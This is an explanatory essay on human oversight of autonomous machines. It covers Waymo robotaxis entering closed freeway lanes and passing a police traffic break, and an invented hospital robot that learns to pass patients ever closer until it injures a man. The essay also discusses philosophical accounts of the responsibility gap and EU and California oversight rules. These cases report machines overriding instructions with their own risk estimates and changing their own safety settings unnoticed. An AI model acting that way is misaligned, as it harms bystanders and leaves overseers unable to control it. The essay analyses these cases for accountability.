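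So the car did obey the officer at first, and the difficulty was judging how long the order lasted. Under a cautious rule, a signal to stop would remain in force until the officer or another authorised person cancelled it, even if a lorry blocked the car's view of the officer. A signal to go would lapse as soon as the car lost sight of the officer, because the officer might have changed it. But the car might keep waiting after the officer had left, so after a while it would need to ask a remote agent.

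Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. The car could accept a signal to stop from anyone but require better evidence before it drives on, as with a remote agent's answer about a school bus. A uniform is some evidence, though an impostor can buy one. Hogan also imagines an officer who diverts a robotaxi onto a freeway that it isn't allowed to use. The officer's order then conflicts with the regulator's, and the car would do best to pull over and ask for help.

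### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

California police sometimes slow a whole freeway with a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This creates a gap in the traffic so that workers can, for example, clear debris from the road. There is no sign to read, and Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

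On 6 November, a Waymo tried to get past a patrol car that was weaving to create a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers, and Potter reports that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The Waymo may not have recognised the weaving as a command, and if so, a rule about whom to obey would not have prevented its apparent disobedience.

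Road workers, who may be out of sight, also give orders with traffic cones. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. The company updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to NHTSA's recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents and is still working on a permanent remedy.

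Waymo had recalled its cars for a similar fault earlier in the year, after they entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. Some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, and others may have entered it by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, a car might detect the cones but drive past them to avoid something it rates as more dangerous. This resembles the problem Milli and colleagues describe, in which a machine departs from an instruction because its own estimate omits something important, such as the people working behind the cones.

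California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its freeway ban on Waymo on 11 November by changing the company's permit, so the order went to the company and not to its cars. A department spokesperson quoted in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) said that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In the meantime, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

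Local officials in California can now also direct a whole fleet of driverless cars through the company that runs it. Under rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved in April 2026, emergency officials can declare an area off limits, which means driverless cars inside must leave and no others may enter, according to Sierra Daily News. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

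Such an order doesn't require the car to see or interpret gestures, and the company can check that it comes from a real official. But a car on a freeway at 100 km/h travels more than three kilometres in two minutes. An officer who needs it to stop before it reaches a road crew still has to rely on the car to understand a raised hand or a weaving patrol car.

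## Who is responsible when control is divided?

When people divide control of a machine, several of them are usually responsible for what it does, but after an accident each may have a good excuse. Regulators often hold the company responsible for fixing the fault, as California did when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways. It is harder to decide whether anyone deserves blame for the fault, and philosophers have argued about that for more than twenty years.

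### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could control it and roughly foresee its behaviour. The maker of a toaster can do both. But a machine that keeps learning from experience after it is sold may act in ways its maker cannot predict or prevent, and its user understands it even less. Blaming the machine makes no sense, so if it hurts someone, nobody seems to deserve the blame. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

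An invented accident shows how this might happen. A care robot is taking clean linen to a hospital ward when it finds a parked bed blocking half the corridor. It asks a remote operator for advice. She works for the hospital and looks after 12 robots. She sees the bed and a free strip of floor beside it, and marks a path along the strip. The robot checks the path with its sensors and sets off. A 78-year-old man with a walking frame comes out of a side room. The robot passes 20 cm from him and catches the frame, and he falls and breaks his wrist.

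The robot kept 60 cm away from people when the hospital bought it. In the course of 4,000 trips, it learned to pass closer because this saved time, and it never touched anyone. The engineers knew it learned from its trips, but not that it had learned to pass closer. The ward manager assumed the operator was watching. The operator had been taught in training that the robot kept its distance, and she assumed it still did. By Matthias's standard, all three can say they did not foresee the robot's behaviour.

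### Tracking and tracing

The best-known proposal for closing the gap is meaningful human control. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the term comes from a 2013 report on autonomous weapons by the campaign group Article 36. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers in Delft, defined it more precisely. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an act if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory from one person's mind to a system of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

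The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently were the reason different. The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and their own role, and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

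In the corridor, the most important reason was that the man was frail and could not jump aside. The robot did not track his frailty, because it would also have passed a healthy porter coming out of the room at a distance of 20 cm. It did track the operator's instruction, because it would have taken another path if she had marked one.

Tracing also fails, although every role was filled. The operator understood her duty to keep patients safe but was wrong about the robot. The engineers understood the learning method but did not know what it had produced on this ward. The manager understood the ward but misunderstood the operator's job. On this account, the robot was not under meaningful human control, even though a human was in the loop when it chose its path.

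One condition can hold without the other. Suppose an engineer had noticed the 20 cm passes, understood the danger and accepted it. Tracing would succeed, and the hospital would know whom to blame, but the man would still have fallen. Or suppose the robot had learned to give people with walking frames plenty of room, and nobody at the company or the hospital knew why. It would track the right reason, but no one would be answerable if it stopped doing so.

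### Whose reasons count

The operator wanted to get the robot past the bed, the manager wanted the linen delivered and her patients safe, and the man wanted to reach the bathroom. A machine can't always respond to everyone's reasons at once, and the original account leaves open whose reasons it should track.

In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguished proximal reasons from distal ones. Proximal reasons are close to the action, such as the intention to go round this bed now. Distal reasons are broader and more remote, such as a hospital's commitment to protect frail patients. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The care robot failed similarly because it responded to a proximal reason but not a distal one.

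Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that only normative reasons should count, meaning considerations that speak for or against an action whether or not they motivate anyone. On this view, if the manager cared only about delivery times, a robot that tracked her wishes perfectly would not be under meaningful control. But Veluwenkamp saw a difficulty with this view. A frail patient's safety may be a reason for anyone to act. If so, we can't tell from the robot's response to it whose reason the robot is tracking, or who is responsible for the robot.

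Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles connect such reasons to particular people. The manager, unlike a passer-by, has a special duty to protect this man because she runs the ward. This works well for their example of a research leader whose AI secretary answers her mail and declines meetings for her. It works less well in the corridor, where the manager, the operator and the engineers all have roles that require them to protect patients, and Baum and colleagues do not rank those roles. They leave cases with several people in charge for later work, so their reply does not yet cover most hospitals.

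### Whether anyone can measure it

Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, and that its supporters disagree about how to apply it. The United States has criticised the concept as subjective and ambiguous. A requirement for meaningful human control is of little use to a hospital buying a robot, because nobody knows how to check whether it has been met.

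Parts of it can be tested, though. Tracking is about what the robot would do if a reason changed, so an engineer can change the reason and watch what the robot does. Suppose the robot passes a volunteer with a walking frame 50 times and the same volunteer without one 50 times. If it slows down in 48 of the first 50 passes and 3 of the others, it responds to the frame, but if the counts are 25 and 24, it doesn't. Such a test covers one reason, and a ward has dozens of others, such as a visitor with hot tea or a patient who can't see. The controllability tests in ISO/IEC TS 8200 can't replace this kind of test, because they could show that a nurse can stop the robot but not that it slows down for the right people.

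An examiner can test tracing by asking people about the machine. The operator would have said that the robot keeps 60 cm away, and an examiner who checked last week's log would have found that she was wrong. In 2023 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that designers can work towards. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Neither the test nor the properties set a threshold for passing, so two honest examiners could still disagree about whether a robot has enough of each property.

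An examiner can also miss a problem by looking at actions one at a time. The AI secretary has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, whom its owner has a duty to supervise. The robot's passing distance fell by 40 cm over 4,000 trips, an average of a tenth of a millimetre per trip, so no single trip would have looked alarming. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to write down in advance an agent's purposes, its limits and when it should ask a human, and then to inspect long stretches of its behaviour and revise what they wrote.

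### Whether the gap exists

In 2023 Frank Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argued that Matthias's problem is real but badly described, and called it a "control gap" instead. In their view, the task is to build machines whose risks are morally acceptable, rather than to find somebody to blame after harm occurs. In the corridor case, this shifts attention from the operator's eight seconds of work to the decision to let a robot change its own safety distance.

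Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, goes further, arguing that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He separates blame from answerability, which is the duty to explain and justify what happened to those with a right to ask. The man with the broken wrist can demand an answer from the hospital even if nobody there was at fault. The hospital may reply that the robot did nothing wrong, or that something went wrong but nobody could reasonably have known. It may also have to apologise. The question of blame arises only if the hospital has no justification or excuse.

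David Shoemaker, another philosopher, objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid, and nobody has an opportunity to respond to a danger they can't foresee. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. Although the operator had no chance to stop this particular fall, the hospital had months to take precautions against falls in general, and taking them would have been a response to the same reasons. The hospital is therefore answerable even for a fall it could not have predicted.

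Baum and colleagues use this idea to work out who should answer for which failure. The table applies their scheme to the corridor, treating the hospital as the single body in charge:

| What went wrong | In the corridor | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions were inadequate | The hospital never specified extra room for frail patients | The hospital |
| The software could not take up the instructions | The hospital did specify it, but the robot has only one distance setting for all obstacles | The maker |
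| The robot did not follow them | The setting was correct, and the robot passed too close anyway | The maker |
| Nobody checked | The log had shown closer and closer passes for months | The hospital, or the maker if the log was unreadable |
| Nothing that anyone could have known about | Everyone took proper care, and the man still fell | The hospital, without blame |

More than one row can apply. The maker's responsibility does not reduce the hospital's, so if both failed, each is fully answerable to the man.

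This seems right as far as it goes, but it closes the gap partly by changing what counts as filling it. Matthias asked who could fairly take the blame, and in the last row the answer is still nobody. A patient may be satisfied with a full explanation and an apology, or may feel that the hospital is politely saying it was no one's fault. Baum and colleagues also accept that paperwork can turn into "oversight theatre", in which a company writes rules and files inspection reports without controlling anything. They think their scheme makes this easier to spot but concede that it does not prevent it.

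### The moral crumple zone

The danger is often that people blame the wrong person rather than no one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

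One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, and many accounts blame the crash on them. But they had to take over suddenly, with confusing information, and automation had given them little chance to practise the task.

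The death of Elaine Herzberg also fits the pattern, though not perfectly. A self-driving Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to predict her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and driver supervision. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was not simply a scapegoat, because she had neglected her job. But that job was to monitor a car in which she seldom had to intervene, and decades of research had shown that people do this kind of work badly.

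In the corridor, the remote operator is the obvious person to hold responsible, because the log has her name on the path, while the change in the robot's passing distance is not attributed to anyone. A journalist could truthfully write in a headline that a human had sent the robot towards the patient, much as one trade magazine blamed human error for the school bus incident in Austin before investigators had named a cause.

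Tracing can make this worse if a company thinks it only has to name someone. A hospital could appoint a "responsible person" for its robots, send her on a one-day course and give her no power to take them out of service. The hospital would then have someone to blame, but it would not control the robots any better. The property proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues rules this out, because her responsibility would far exceed her authority. A fair investigation would examine what the operator could see, how many robots she was looking after, what the hospital had told her about them, and whether she could have refused to answer.

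### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Its Article 14 applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, which include some safety-related products and systems for listed uses such as hiring and education. The provider, usually the maker, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who do the overseeing must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

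- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has decided;
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state".

The last item allows for cases where stopping is itself dangerous, as it was for many of the stranded robotaxis. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that where appropriate a system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. When a system is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 contains no such rule for a robot about to do something irreversible.

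Article 14 mostly concerns the provider. A separate article requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Scholars disagree about how much more the hospital has to do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the provider must specify oversight measures but the deployer has no clear duty to carry them out. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, but they think this duty does not clearly include setting up complex oversight. Baum and colleagues, by contrast, read the Act as requiring the provider to make oversight possible and the deployer to organise it.

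The difference could decide the corridor case. Suppose the maker's instructions recommend one operator for every six robots and a weekly check of passing distances. The hospital assigns a trained operator but gives her 12 robots and skips the checks. It has probably broken the law on the generous reading, but on the other reading it may have done almost everything the law requires.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Article 14 suits software agents. Particular events can trigger a shutdown only if someone has foreseen them, and an agent may have no safe state to return to after an irreversible action. Many agents also won't be high-risk. The assistant that books a weekend in Lisbon is not a safety component and has nothing to do with hiring or schools, so Article 14 would probably not apply to it.

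Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and those for products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

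### Which European rules cover a robot

In 2026 the amending law also moved machinery, which includes most robots, from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act that lists European product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply to Section A products on top of the product law, but mostly do not apply directly to Section B products.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must add requirements equivalent to the AI Act's to the Machinery Regulation, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adds them, it is unclear exactly what a robot's maker will have to provide for human oversight.

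For a care robot, the answer depends on what kind of product it legally is:

| The robot counts as | Main source of oversight rules |
|---|---|
| Machinery, such as a linen carrier | The Machinery Regulation, with added AI requirements by August 2028 |
| A medical device | Medical device law, plus Article 14 from August 2028 if it is high-risk |
| A household appliance | Possibly neither of these, since the Machinery Regulation excludes many such appliances |

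Two robots with the same body and software could fall under different rules if one maker advertises its robot for therapy and the other for carrying bed sheets. A robot that also reads patients' emotions could come under the AI Act for that reason alone, since emotion recognition is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Under the amended definition, an AI program in a robot has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that detects people in the robot's path would qualify, but software that only plans faster routes would not, even though the wish to save time led to the fall in the corridor.

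Industry and labour disagree about the change. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, welcomed it in *AI omnibus* (2026) and estimated that it would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, but objected that medical devices still face both sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* confirms that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning because AI increasingly performs functions once left to mechanical guards or human judgement.

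The critics have a point about at least one gap in the amending law, which lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must reflect in the machinery rules. The list includes Article 14 but not the article that requires a deployer to assign oversight to trained people with authority. A maker may therefore have to build a robot that a competent person can oversee, without a matching rule that requires the hospital to provide that person. Workplace safety law fills some of this gap, but it mainly protects employees rather than patients such as the man with the walking frame.

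### What the Machinery Regulation already requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and sets detailed rules on control. A machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and the stop must take priority over any command to start. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. If there are several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls. A nurse and a remote operator therefore could not steer a robot at the same time, but either could stop it. A lost connection must also not create a hazard.

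A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to receive information from it. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, describes this supervisory function as a way to stop such machines safely from a distance. Designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", a rule that is consistent with research on vigilance but does not specify how many machines one person may supervise.

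The regulation comes close to answering Matthias on learning machines. The maker must prevent a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that learns to pass frail people at 20 cm has made such a change. The maker could not defend itself by saying it had not foreseen that change, because it had a duty to set limits that the robot's learning could not alter.

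The machine must also record data about its software's safety-related decisions, and the maker must ensure that the data are kept for a year. At 20 trips a day, the robot's 4,000 trips took 200 days, so the whole drift from 60 cm to 20 cm would still be on record. But the European Parliament and Council require this record only so that a maker can prove to a national authority that its machine meets the requirements. The regulation does not give the patient or the operator a right to see it, though the operator might need it to show that she was not at fault.

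Under a new European directive on product liability, the man could be compensated for his broken wrist even if philosophers never agree on who was to blame. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. When courts judge whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning. They can also order a company to disclose evidence.

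### The standard for personal care robots

ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, gives more specific guidance on robots that work close to people. It covers mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry; physical assistant robots, which support or strengthen a person's movements; and robots that carry people. It excludes robots that are medical devices. The standard is voluntary, but makers have used it to show that their robots comply with European machinery law.

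Most of its requirements concern the maker, who must assess the hazards, limit the robot's speed and force, provide ways to stop it, and tell users about any remaining risks. It also covers wrong decisions by the robot, which the maker can address by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the damage a wrong one can do. For the linen robot, that could mean better detection of walking frames, or a speed so low near people that a collision would not knock anyone over. The low speed is the safer choice when nobody can list everything the robot may fail to recognise.

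ISO 13482 treats safety chiefly as a property of the robot and its instructions. It doesn't specify how quickly a remote operator should respond, what she needs to see before suggesting a path, or who is responsible for her advice. A robot could meet the standard when it is sold and still depend, a year later, on an operator who has too many screens to watch.

### California's rules for remote help

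California has had to deal with remote staff more directly, because driverless cars have been on its streets for years. State law defines the operator of an autonomous car as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. Testing rules from 2018 required a company to have a communication link to each driverless car, monitor the car's status, and train its remote operators. A remote operator needed the right class of driving licence and had to be able to talk to the passengers, but the ability to drive the car remotely was optional.

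Those rules were written for a person who monitors a particular car. They are harder to apply to a remote assistance agent, who serves the whole fleet and neither drives a car nor engages its technology.

Since July 2026, a state law has let police officers issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Companies must also give emergency officials a telephone line and a way to speak to a remote human through the car. Rules the Department of Motor Vehicles approved in April set time limits for answering these calls and clearing an area. Neither the law nor the rules set a deadline for answering the car's own requests for help, the step that failed in the San Francisco blackout.

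The notice goes to the company whether its software or a remote agent made the mistake. The agent is therefore less likely to be blamed in public, but the company can still dismiss them and leave a badly worded question on the screen for their replacement.
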